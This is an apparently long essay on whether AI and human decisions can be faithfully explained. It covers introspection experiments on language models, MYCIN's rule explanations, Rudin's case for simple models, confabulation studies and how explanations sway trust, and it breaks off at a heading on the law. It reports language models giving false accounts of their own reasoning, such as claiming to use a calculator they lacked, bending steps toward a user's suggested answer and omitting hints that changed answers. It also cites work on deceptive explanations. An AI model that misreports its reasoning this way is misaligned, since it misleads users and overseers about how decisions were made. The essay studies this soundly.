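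When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model's computation. The model had learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, and it had learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Neither process required the description to match the method the model used.

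The same model's stated reasoning is sometimes faithful. When it wrote out steps for finding the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see that it did use the square root of 64. But when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate, it once wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and another time adjusted its steps to arrive at an answer the user had suggested. So a faithful explanation of one answer doesn't show that the model's next explanation will be faithful.

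### Predicting its own answers

A model might nevertheless have information about itself that no outsider has, which researchers call privileged access. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking models about their own hypothetical answers. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of the word it would add next to a list of animals, without writing out any reasoning first.

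Before being trained to do so, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of question. They also trained other models on the same examples. If the examples were the only source of information, another capable model trained on them should have predicted the behaviour just as well.

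Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own answers more accurately than the other model did. Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own answers correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not close the gap, since its accuracy levelled off at about 35%.

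The models also learned about the probabilities of their other answers, although the training examples included only each model's most likely one. Suppose a model asked for an animal answers "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. When predicting the second letter of its answer, it should give "a" a probability of 70%. In one test, training reduced Llama's average error in these probabilities from 23 to 8.7 percentage points. GPT-4o trained on Llama's answers still had an error of 21.3 points.

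In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict its new behaviour. Its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the predictions had at least partly followed the change.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate their own answer internally and then identify the requested property. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when predicting the tone of a film review they would write. It would also limit how much self-prediction can help explain a model's decisions. A loan officer who imagines reviewing an application may correctly predict that she would refuse it without knowing which fact would make her do so.

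In one test, which was closer to asking for a reason, models had to predict whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make them change their answer. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Both models had learned to predict the effect in training, and Llama had no advantage in predicting its own behavior.

The advantage in the other tests may also come from differences in the models' training data. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that such differences may make each model better at predicting itself, without either examining its internal states. That study asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared their answers with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of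 similar models. Binder and colleagues partly guard against this objection by testing pairs of models in both directions, but they didn't compare nearly identical models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar negative result from the same year. Models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly they choose words, than at predicting that of other models. The survey concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

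### Detecting an inserted concept

Researchers can also add a pattern to a model's activations and test whether the model can detect it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a test on Claude Opus 4.1. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations. In some trials they then added the pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and in others they added nothing. The model sometimes correctly reported that something had been added and named the concept. It did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it must have detected the concept from its activations.

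A model that always claims to notice a thought would be right in every trial with an injection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) therefore compares two rates:

detection rate = P(model reports a thought | injection)

false positive rate = P(model reports a thought | no injection)

Only a detection rate above the false positive rate counts as evidence of awareness. Detection rates varied considerably between concepts, with 242 of the 500 tested at 32% or higher and the rest below. The injected patterns accounted for 44% of this variation, so whether a model reports a state depends partly on which state it is.

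A model may also have information that it does not report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen-32B while it processed the earlier part of a conversation. By default the model denied that anything had happened, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded only in the last layers. After it read a document arguing that AI systems can introspect, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. It also identified the concepts better. The information its reports carried about which of nine equally likely concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, while perfect identification would require about 3.2 bits.

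These experiments show that a model's report can depend on an internal state, but not that the report explains a decision. When a model correctly reports the concept of lightning, the report doesn't show whether that concept affected any of the model's answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also warns that everything in the response beyond detecting and naming the concept may be made up.

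### Training on the results of interventions

Li and colleagues used outside methods to find out how a model works and then trained a copy of the model to predict the results, much as the lender above could train an output on labels that come from changing h2. One task concerned hints in multiple-choice questions, and another concerned activations inside the model. In the second task, for example, the model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replaced one of its activations with the corresponding one from "Rome is the capital of", and the copy had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, what the new answer would be.

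The table shows how often each model's prediction about Qwen3-8B was completely correct.

| Model making the prediction | Replaced activation | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made most of the difference. Even a different model, once trained, described the effects of hints on Qwen far better than untrained Qwen did. Using a copy of the same model also helped, by 10 percentage points for activations and 25 for hints. So language models usually leave out the effects of hints because ordinary training does little to reward reporting them, and further training can change this.

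In a third task, the models had to describe what kind of text activates a given pattern inside Llama-3.1-8B. On patterns from ordinary text, the trained copy scored 49.7 out of 100. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, scored 33.8, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of Llama-3.1-8B with similar activations, scored 49.3. Having similar activations therefore seems to matter more than being the same model. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, because the larger model did much better when they first trained a conversion between its activations and the smaller model's.

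*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that such results follow from the architecture. A model already works with its own patterns of activation, whereas any other model has to translate them first, so the advantage is not evidence of introspection in the psychological sense. The objection seems right, but it matters more to a psychologist than to someone who wants a decision explained. An applicant who is told that a refusal depended on a particular entry in the form needs that explanation to be true, whichever network gave it.

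Another reason for caution is that the copy does not strictly explain itself, because it describes the original model while its own weights change during training. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) addresses this problem with experiments that kept the training explanations fixed while the model's behaviour drifted away from them. The model's self-explanations described its current behaviour better than the behaviour on which the training explanations were based.

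The training labels can be wrong too, since they come from interpretability methods with their own errors. Predicting that an answer would change without a hint is a counterfactual explanation, which leaves out the steps from the hint to the answer. Li and colleagues recommend always checking such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

### What a model can put into words

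*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes testing a report's faithfulness by checking whether the report and the decision share parts of the computation, which doesn't require examining the report's content. In the loan network, an output would share a part with the score if it used h2 to decide whether to mention high debt, but not if it had its own separate hidden units. Sharing a part makes it easier for the report to change when the decision does, but the report could still be wrong, for example if the output used h2 but called it "low income".

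*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic released in July 2026, examines how much of a model's computation its reports can draw on in this way. The researchers measured how a small change in a layer's activations affects what the model goes on to say. In the loan network, this is easy to work out: raising h1 by a small amount raises the score by twice that amount, and raising h2 lowers the score by the same amount. In a language model the effect depends on the context, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 texts. Apart from a rescaling step, they calculated

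word scores = W·J·h

where h is the list of activations, J is the average effect of changing them on the activations of the final layer, and W converts those into a score for every word in the vocabulary. A high score means that the activations tend to make the model say that word at some point, even if it doesn't say it now.

These words include steps in the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" scores highly in the model's middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated step, similar replacements produced the expected answer 70% of the time.

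The same patterns control what the model reports. The researchers asked it to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of a concept into these word patterns and a remainder, then tried to change the reported item by replacing only one part. Replacing the word patterns moved the new item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, although the word patterns made up only 6–7% of the variation in the representation. So if someone asked the model about the spider question, the pattern it needed to say "spider" would be one that had also helped to produce the answer.

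Much of the computation does not depend on these patterns. In one test, researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read a Spanish passage. When asked, the model named French as the language of the passage and the franc, rather than the peseta, as the country's currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Results were similar for eight passages. The model thus used different parts of its computation to name the language and to choose which language to write in, so a report based on the first would misdescribe the second.

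In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length. It broke its lines in the right place, although no number scored highly in its activations. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in its activations and the model answered "46". Replacing the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but not where the model broke its lines. The model could give the right number when asked, but only through a computation that it had not used to break the lines.

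The method is approximate and finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, so the model may be able to report some things that the method misses. The tests also use short questions with known answers, and a model that can report a step may not do so when asked for a reason.

The paper also reports an experiment in which training a model's explanations changed its decisions. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now scored highly in its activations, and removing the activation patterns for those words largely undid the improvement. A learned explanation can therefore help produce a decision. Li and colleagues also suggest training models to behave as their explanations describe.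 A lender who tried this would still have to intervene on the network to find out whether the stated reason affected the refusal.

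## Whether rule-based programs and people explain their decisions better

Checking a network's stated reasons requires intervening on the network, but this is a weakness of networks only if something else explains its decisions better. Saba thinks programs with explicit rules do, because they combine symbols with fixed meanings. A medical program from the 1970s shows how much such rules can explain.

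### How MYCIN answered "why"

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built with physicians, identified the organisms that caused serious infections and recommended antibiotics. It used hundreds of if-then rules. Under Rule 37, for example, if an organism is rod-shaped and passes two other laboratory tests, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, then there is strong evidence, rated 0.8 out of 1, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

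Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the physician could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital. In reply to WHY, it printed Rule 37 and listed the conditions it had already established. A second WHY produced the rule for which MYCIN needed the organism's family. The physician could also type HOW to ask where an established fact came from. MYCIN then printed the rule it had used, or a reminder that the physician had supplied the fact in answer to question 11.

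To make this possible, MYCIN recorded every goal it pursued, every rule it tried and the condition that made a rule fail. Its programmers built all the rules from 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence. The explanations were faithful because MYCIN printed the rules it had applied.

The explanations given by MYCIN, a rule-based program, answered only one kind of question. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, points out that MYCIN answered every WHY with the rule that needed the information it had asked for and the goal that the rule served, even when a physician wanted to know why the rule was correct.

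### What the rules left out

Clancey ran into this problem when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained nothing about bones or teeth, so it could apply and print the rule but not justify it. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he understood every word of the rule and still couldn't see why it was correct.

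MYCIN also couldn't justify the order of its questions. It tried rules in numerical order, which depended only on when someone had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true explanation was that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543, which teaches a student nothing about diagnosis. The order of conditions within a rule did sometimes have a purpose. One rule checks whether the patient is over 17 before checking whether the patient is an alcoholic, because its authors assumed that children are not alcoholics, but the rule doesn't state that assumption.

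Clancey then wrote a program that supplied justifications for MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. It related each rule to the usual course of an infection, in which organisms enter the body, travel to the site of the infection, multiply and cause symptoms. For a rule linking alcoholism to one type of meningitis, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible. This explains why the rule is reasonable, but MYCIN did not go through these steps when applying it. Clancey doubted that it should, because physicians often can't confirm such steps directly and infer them from the diagnosis.

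Physicians had similar trouble. They very often couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed when Clancey and his colleagues asked them to. Some did answer, but so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing steps they had consciously taken. Clancey thinks that experts leave out the intermediate steps because these hardly change from one patient to the next.

Many of MYCIN's rules were therefore associations between findings and diagnoses, with numbers for their strength. A fitted network also contains weighted associations. MYCIN's had the advantage that a physician could read them and notice if one was medically absurd. But neither a rule nor a weight includes the reason for it. The symbolic loan program can print that it refuses margins below £20,000, but not why it uses that threshold rather than £15,000.

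### When rules become hard to follow

The advantage of readable rules shrinks as their number grows. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton asks whether a person could take a model's input and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. By this test, a compact neural network can be easier to follow than a long list of rules or a deep decision tree.

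The loan network, for example, takes three lines of arithmetic, while a decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions on every path has more than a million endpoints. An applicant could check the 20 answers that led to a refusal, but nobody could read the whole tree to see whom else it would refuse. If a lender combined the votes of 500 such trees, a single refusal would depend on 10,000 answers.

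In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli places long rule lists and large collections of trees between simple models and deep networks. An expert can inspect them piece by piece but can't take them in all at once. He thinks deep networks differ in kind because their inputs interact in ways people can't disentangle by inspection. The experiments on Othello and modular addition suggest he is too pessimistic about some networks, although researchers needed interventions and a lot of work to understand those networks.

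### Rudin's argument for simple models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions and then try to explain them. She argues that a simplified model used to explain a black box must be wrong on some inputs, because if it agreed with the black box on every input, people could use it instead. Where the two disagree, the simplified model misdescribes the black box's decisions, and the people who rely on it may not know which decisions those are.

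The margin rule is a simplified model of this kind, because it fails for some applicants with debts above £20,000. Lenders can use the rule safely if they know this, but if they know only that it is usually right, they can't tell whether to trust it for a particular applicant.

Rudin proposes instead fitting a model that people can read from the start. One of her examples predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Rudin reports that on records from one Florida county, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use. Zerilli mentions a tool with 137 variables whose results researchers could predict from a defendant's age and number of previous convictions.

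A court has little reason to prefer a model that nobody can read when a short list of rules is just as accurate. The case for rules is weaker for images, because a short list of rules about pixels would be neither accurate nor informative. Even the rules for rating defendants have the gap that Clancey found in MYCIN. They show exactly how a 19-year-old man was rated a risk, but not why his age and sex should count against him.

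Rudin's argument applies to simplified models that stand in for the whole black box, but not to every explanation. For example, "The penalty for high debt played no part in your refusal" is completely true of the loan network's decision about the first applicant, even though it couldn't replace the network because it doesn't predict any other decision.

### Can a simplified explanation be good enough?

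Scientists often simplify on purpose, and Zerilli sees no reason why an explanation of a network can't also be simplified if it reliably predicts what the network will do. He describes a network that classified photographs as wolves or huskies. A simplified model showed that the network relied on snow, because most wolves in the training photographs stood in snow. This explanation left out nearly all of the network's computation, but it was enough to show that the network classified the photographs on a bad basis.

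*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) compares explanations to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding some of its contents. People can absorb only so much information, so explanations of larger models have to discard more. Sarkar also distinguishes incomplete models from incorrect ones. The equations for fluid flow are incomplete because they leave out the fluid's particles. Ancient astronomers predicted the planets' positions well using an incorrect model, which placed the Earth at the centre.

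Sarkar points out that both kinds of model can be useful, but the difference matters to someone who wants to contest a decision. "Your income was too close to your debt" only partly explains why the first applicant was refused, but "Your debt was above the safe limit" is incorrect and might lead the applicant to challenge a limit that had no effect.

An explanation can also predict decisions well and still be wrong. Zerilli describes a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A simplified model might predict its scores accurately by citing race. Zerilli calls this explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, since it reveals the correlation. But accurate prediction isn't enough for a defendant, whose grounds for appeal could depend on whether the score was based on race or criminal history. Engineers also know roughly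 when the equations for fluid flow stop working, whereas users of a simplified model often don't know where it fails. Rudin's objection is strongest in those cases.

### Joining networks with rules

Some researchers try to combine the accuracy of networks with the readability of rules. *Symbols and Neurons*, a review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano published in July 2026, covers 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025. In 79 of them, researchers extracted rules or other symbolic descriptions from trained networks. In 71, they used symbolic knowledge to constrain training. In the other 123, they built hybrids in which a network and a symbolic system work together.

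Researchers used hybrids more after 2020, and reported that these could learn from fewer examples and leave a trace of their reasoning. But Stan and colleagues found that the studies evaluated explanations in too many different ways to compare easily, and that few tested them on people. One open problem they list is measuring, at a large scale, whether explanations identify the actual causes of decisions. Their review shows that many systems produce readable explanations, but it doesn't establish how faithful these are.

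Whether a hybrid system's trace explains its decision depends on how the system's parts connect. *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning* (Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues, 2019) discusses a design in which a network makes the decision and a separate knowledge base, a store of facts and rules, produces the explanation. They object that this explains what the network should have learned rather than what it learned. A disagreement between the two can reveal a mistake, but agreement doesn't show that the network reasoned as the knowledge base did.

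In another design, the network only detects features and the rules make the decision. Suppose a network reads scanned payslips and passes each applicant's income to the symbolic loan program. If the network misreads £35,000 as £30,000, the program will refuse an applicant with a debt of £15,000 and print a correct trace of how it applied its rules to the wrong income. To explain the mistake, someone still has to explain why the network misread the payslip.

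In a 2019 paper, Bennetot and colleagues instead proposed building the knowledge base from what the network has learned, then using it to correct the network. If photographs of older people often included park benches, for example, a network might label anyone near a bench as old. The knowledge base would list the words that the network is likely to confuse, and further training would teach it to favor neither word unless the person's appearance showed which was right. The paper didn't test the method on realistic data.

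### What people report about their own choices

Unlike rules, people can say why they made a decision, but psychologists have found that their explanations can be sincere but wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe a survey in which they asked 52 people which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have made a difference.

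Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from general beliefs about why someone would make such a choice, instead of observing what caused it. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, interpret the stocking experiment differently. People may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred the latest one if it seemed no worse than the others. Position would then have affected only the order in which they looked, and they would have been right to deny choosing a pair for its position. Their denials would be poor evidence that people lack access to their reasons, although better quality would still have been a false reason for the choice.

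In the 1970s, Gazzaniga and LeDoux tested a patient whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to pick matching pictures. His right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, so it seems to have made up a reason that fitted what it had seen.

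Very few people have had split-brain surgery, and we can't tell from their reports how often people with intact brains make up reasons. Researchers also disagree about how far the surgery separates the two halves of the brain. Pinto and colleagues (2017) found that two patients could report objects on either side of their view, in speech or with either hand.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people with intact brains. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the researchers handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times per participant, they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants noticed at the time in about 13% of these trials. Including people who later said they had suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%.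 The rest defended a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

Peters (2022) points out in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that these participants never gave reasons for their original choice. The experiment shows that they failed to notice the swap, but it doesn't show that they would have been wrong about why they preferred the first face. A quick choice between strangers' faces also differs from a judge's decision after days of evidence. The experiments show that people can give fluent reasons without knowing what caused their choice, much as a language model said it added numbers by carrying the 1. They don't measure how often judges or loan officers do this.

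### The double-standard argument

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. They accept that people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. But they object to requiring a view of a system's inner workings when nobody expects judges to describe how their brains work. They warn that this requirement could lead public bodies to choose simpler systems that make worse decisions.

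Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in order to criticise it:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI systems should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about this.

The psychological experiments give some support to the first premise. Zerilli and colleagues also cite a researcher's remark that a well-dressed applicant is more likely to get a loan from a human credit checker than a scruffy one. A loan officer influenced by clothes would probably mention income when explaining the decision. But Peters objects that Zerilli and colleagues go too far when they conclude, from evidence that people are frequently mistaken about their motives, that human decisions are no more transparent than algorithmic ones. The evidence is compatible with some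 human decisions being much easier to explain.

The second premise is also doubtful. If loan officers and networks are equally opaque, a lender could try to make both more transparent. An engineer can rerun a network on the same application with one entry changed, whereas a loan officer would remember the first version. It is fair to ask for this test of a network even though a person can't be tested the same way. A lender can also use a simpler model, as Rudin recommends, but can't simplify how a loan officer's brain works. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

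Three experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) suggest that people do demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. According to Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, the researchers think this happens because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. If so, that belief explains the double standard but doesn't justify it, though the experiments don't refute the other reasons for demanding more of algorithms.

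### Explaining a network by its beliefs and goals

Zerilli then argues that we can often explain a network's decisions well enough as we ordinarily explain people's actions, by beliefs and goals. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thinks we can treat anything as having beliefs and goals if this helps us predict what it will do. Someone playing against a chess computer can assume that it knows the rules and wants to win. The player can then predict, without knowing anything about its circuits, that it will probably make one of the best four of its 20 or 30 legal moves.

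Zerilli thinks a short explanation that accurately predicts a system's behaviour often lets people judge whether a decision was justified. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the council's reasons, not see scans of the councillors' brains. For example, the council may believe that tall buildings would spoil the parks and want to protect the parks. Residents who know this can dispute the belief or the goal.

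Zerilli applies this to a network that assigns risk scores to prisoners, treating assigning a score as its goal and the generalisations it learned from past cases as some of its beliefs. One might be that a prisoner is high-risk if the offence is rated above 8 for seriousness and the prisoner is over 21. If this were the only rule that made someone high-risk, anyone could predict a low-risk score for an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7. Zerilli uses "belief" for whatever plays the same part in predicting the network as a belief does in predicting a person, without claiming that the network literally believes anything.

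These generalisations are hard to find. Zerilli admits that a generalisation that fits one decision may not hold for others, and may even contradict another generalisation that the network seems to follow. An explanation of one prisoner's score might then mislead another prisoner. He also accepts that people need to know more when a network malfunctions or relies on a puzzling correlation, such as the one between asthma and recovery from pneumonia.

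Zerilli suggests that the predictions should be at least as accurate as those based on people's stated reasons. He expects networks to meet this standard, partly because they have no hidden motives. His reasoning is plausible for a network that only outputs a risk score, but it doesn't extend to a language model that writes its own reasons. Such a model can leave out a hint that changed its answer, whether or not that counts as a hidden motive.

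### Reasons that bind the person who gives them

Peters, a philosopher, thinks this comparison overlooks how giving a reason can affect what a person does later. Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant and says the applicant has too little experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will accuse her of being inconsistent. People learn to expect such criticism, so they try to act on the reasons they have given. Even if the recruiter was wrong about why she rejected the first applicant, her stated reason may help to cause her next decision, and other people can use it to predict what she will do.

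Further choice-blindness experiments support this. Participants who had defended a face they originally rejected tended to choose it when they later saw the same faces again. In another study, researchers misled people about which side they had taken on a political statement. Many accepted and defended the false answer. Their attitudes were still shifted a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

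A typical program that explains a black box does not change how the black box makes later decisions. Peters imagines one that attributes risk scores to age when the black box uses ethnicity. The black box will go on using ethnicity until a programmer notices, however often the program repeats its explanation. People who are used to human reasons may trust the explanation too much, because they expect whoever gives a reason to act on it.

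Peters doesn't claim that people always explain themselves better. They can fail to act on their reasons, and he knows of no study that directly compares how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. He argues that people must usually act on the reasons they give, since they are fairly rarely accused of inconsistency. This is weak evidence, because inconsistency may often go unnoticed. In the choice-blindness experiments, most people didn't notice when an experimenter reversed a choice they had made a few seconds earlier.

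Peters also thinks that experts' intuitions can rest on reasons they have forgotten. A doctor who learned to weigh certain symptoms deliberately may now do so automatically. This could make an unexplained judgment more trustworthy, but Peters acknowledges that people absorb stereotypes in the same way.

### Training a model to act on its stated reasons

Peters's objection concerns systems in which one program explains another's decisions without influencing them. He argues that letting the explanation control the decision would defeat the purpose of using a black box, because a short list of reasons could then replace the black box. But a stated reason can constrain later decisions without determining all of them. For example, a recruiter who has promised to require two years' experience still has to choose among the applicants who have it.

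A language model could work in a similar way. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant with a margin of £15,000 and outputs the reason that the minimum is £20,000. The lender could include this reason in the prompt for every later application, and could also train the model to follow it. The experiment in which a model was trained to state ethical principles suggests that such training can work, because the model then behaved better even when nobody asked for the principles.

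The lender would have to test whether the stated reason affects the decisions. If the model refuses the next applicant, who has a margin of £18,000, the refusal fits the stated reason but could have another cause. The lender could change the saved threshold to £15,000 and run the same application again. If the model then approves it, and does the same for other applicants with margins between the two thresholds, the stated reason helps determine its decisions, as Peters thinks people's reasons do.

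Such a model would meet Peters's objection about prediction. It would still differ from the recruiter, who remembers what she said and may be embarrassed if she contradicts it. A model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one application to the next unless someone saves it, so the lender would have to keep a record of what the model said and correct any lapses.

Neither the model nor the recruiter can make an earlier explanation true by acting on it later. If the model refused the first applicant because of her postcode but gave her margin as the reason, that explanation would still be wrong even if the model decided every later application by margin.

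## What people and the law expect of an explanation

The claim that nobody can explain a network's decisions "in the sense people expect" depends on what people expect. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to one another. Most of this research concerns human behaviour and everyday events, but Miller thinks it also applies to software, partly because people attribute human traits to machines.

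### What people ask for

Miller's main finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, and that a good answer cites a difference between the two cases. The refused applicant, who has an income of £30,000 and a debt of £15,000, might ask why the lender approved her neighbour, who has the same debt and an income of £35,000. The answer is her lower income. If she instead asks why the lender approved her last year, when she had the same income and a debt of £10,000, the answer is her higher debt. Both answers are true of the same refusal, and the lender can check either one by running the network on the two applications being compared.

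The lender still has to know which comparison the applicant has in mind, and people often don't say. Miller suggests using the normal case as a default, which here might be a typical approved applicant.

People also select one or two causes from many, and they tend to choose abnormal ones. When asked why the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, they cite faulty seals and not the oxygen in the air, although the explosion needed both. The loan network subtracts a further £10,000 from every applicant's margin. Without that step, the refused applicant's score would have been 3 and the lender would have approved the loan. The step helped cause the refusal, but it applies to everyone, so most people would leave it out, as they leave out the oxygen. This habit keeps explanations short, but it can hide a rule that is too strict for everybody.

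People also prefer explanations with few causes. In experiments that Miller describes, participants could explain a patient's symptoms by one disease or by several. Many chose the single disease even when given figures showing that the combination was more likely. People may therefore overrate an explanation that attributes a refusal to one factor.

People find statistical explanations much less satisfying than causal ones. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got only 50% on an exam and is told that most students scored about 50%. She would learn more from hearing why most students did badly, and even more from hearing what was wrong with her own answers. Likewise, telling the applicant that most borrowers with her margin fell behind doesn't explain why she would fall behind.

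The repayment records do help explain the network's score. Miller borrows the example of a bag that contains only red balls. That fact explains why someone who reached into the bag took out a red ball, but not why any particular ball is red. In the same way, the repayment records can explain why training produced a network that gives this applicant a low score, even though they don't explain how a small margin leads to missed payments.

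Finally, people adapt their explanations to what the listener knows. In one experiment, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then explained the assault to a partner. If they believed the partner already knew about George's character, they talked about the circumstances, and vice versa. The refused applicant knows her own income and debt but not the margin the lender requires, so a lender who only repeats her figures tells her nothing new.

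### What explanations do to the people who hear them

Miller points out that someone giving an explanation may want to win the listener's trust, while the listener wants to understand. Researchers call an explanation "placebic" if it sounds like a reason but only repeats the decision, as in "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria."

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises several experiments with empty explanations. In one, real and empty explanations similarly raised people's trust in a system that recommended healthy choices. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none. A further experiment, however, found that empty explanations raised trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human.

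Explanations can mislead experts too. *How do I fool you?* (2019) asked 41 domain experts whether they would trust a model enough to deploy it. Experts who could see how the model worked found it untrustworthy. Other experts each saw only one of three explanations of the same model, and two of the three led people to trust it. The answers seemed to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race or gender.

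Explanations can also spread false beliefs. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports its main result in its title and adds that such systems can strengthen belief in misinformation. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on health questions, cites earlier studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially when they knew little about the subject.

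Other results are less alarming. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%. Explanations did not raise people's reported trust in any of them, and lowered it for the most accurate one. People distrusted the worst classifier whatever explanation they saw. They relied on the 76% classifier most when its explanations reflected how it worked, and mistrusted it most when the explanations were random. These participants saw many predictions and could notice mistakes, but an applicant usually sees one decision and cannot judge whether the network is often wrong.

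In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people used a program that searches for good settings. Explanations in the form of rules, pictures or text each raised people's total score on a trust questionnaire, and rules raised scores on five of its six parts. A higher score doesn't show that the program deserved more trust. The *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) used a game to compare a more accurate system with a less accurate one. Participants accepted even the less accurate system more readily if they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it.

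*Trust Me on This* (2026) measured how explanations changed each participant's trust in answers from language models that look up documents before answering. Trust did not always match the answers' quality, and some participants ignored the explanations because they felt they already knew the topic. Together, these experiments support Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that people's approval of an explanation doesn't show that it is faithful.

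### What the law requires

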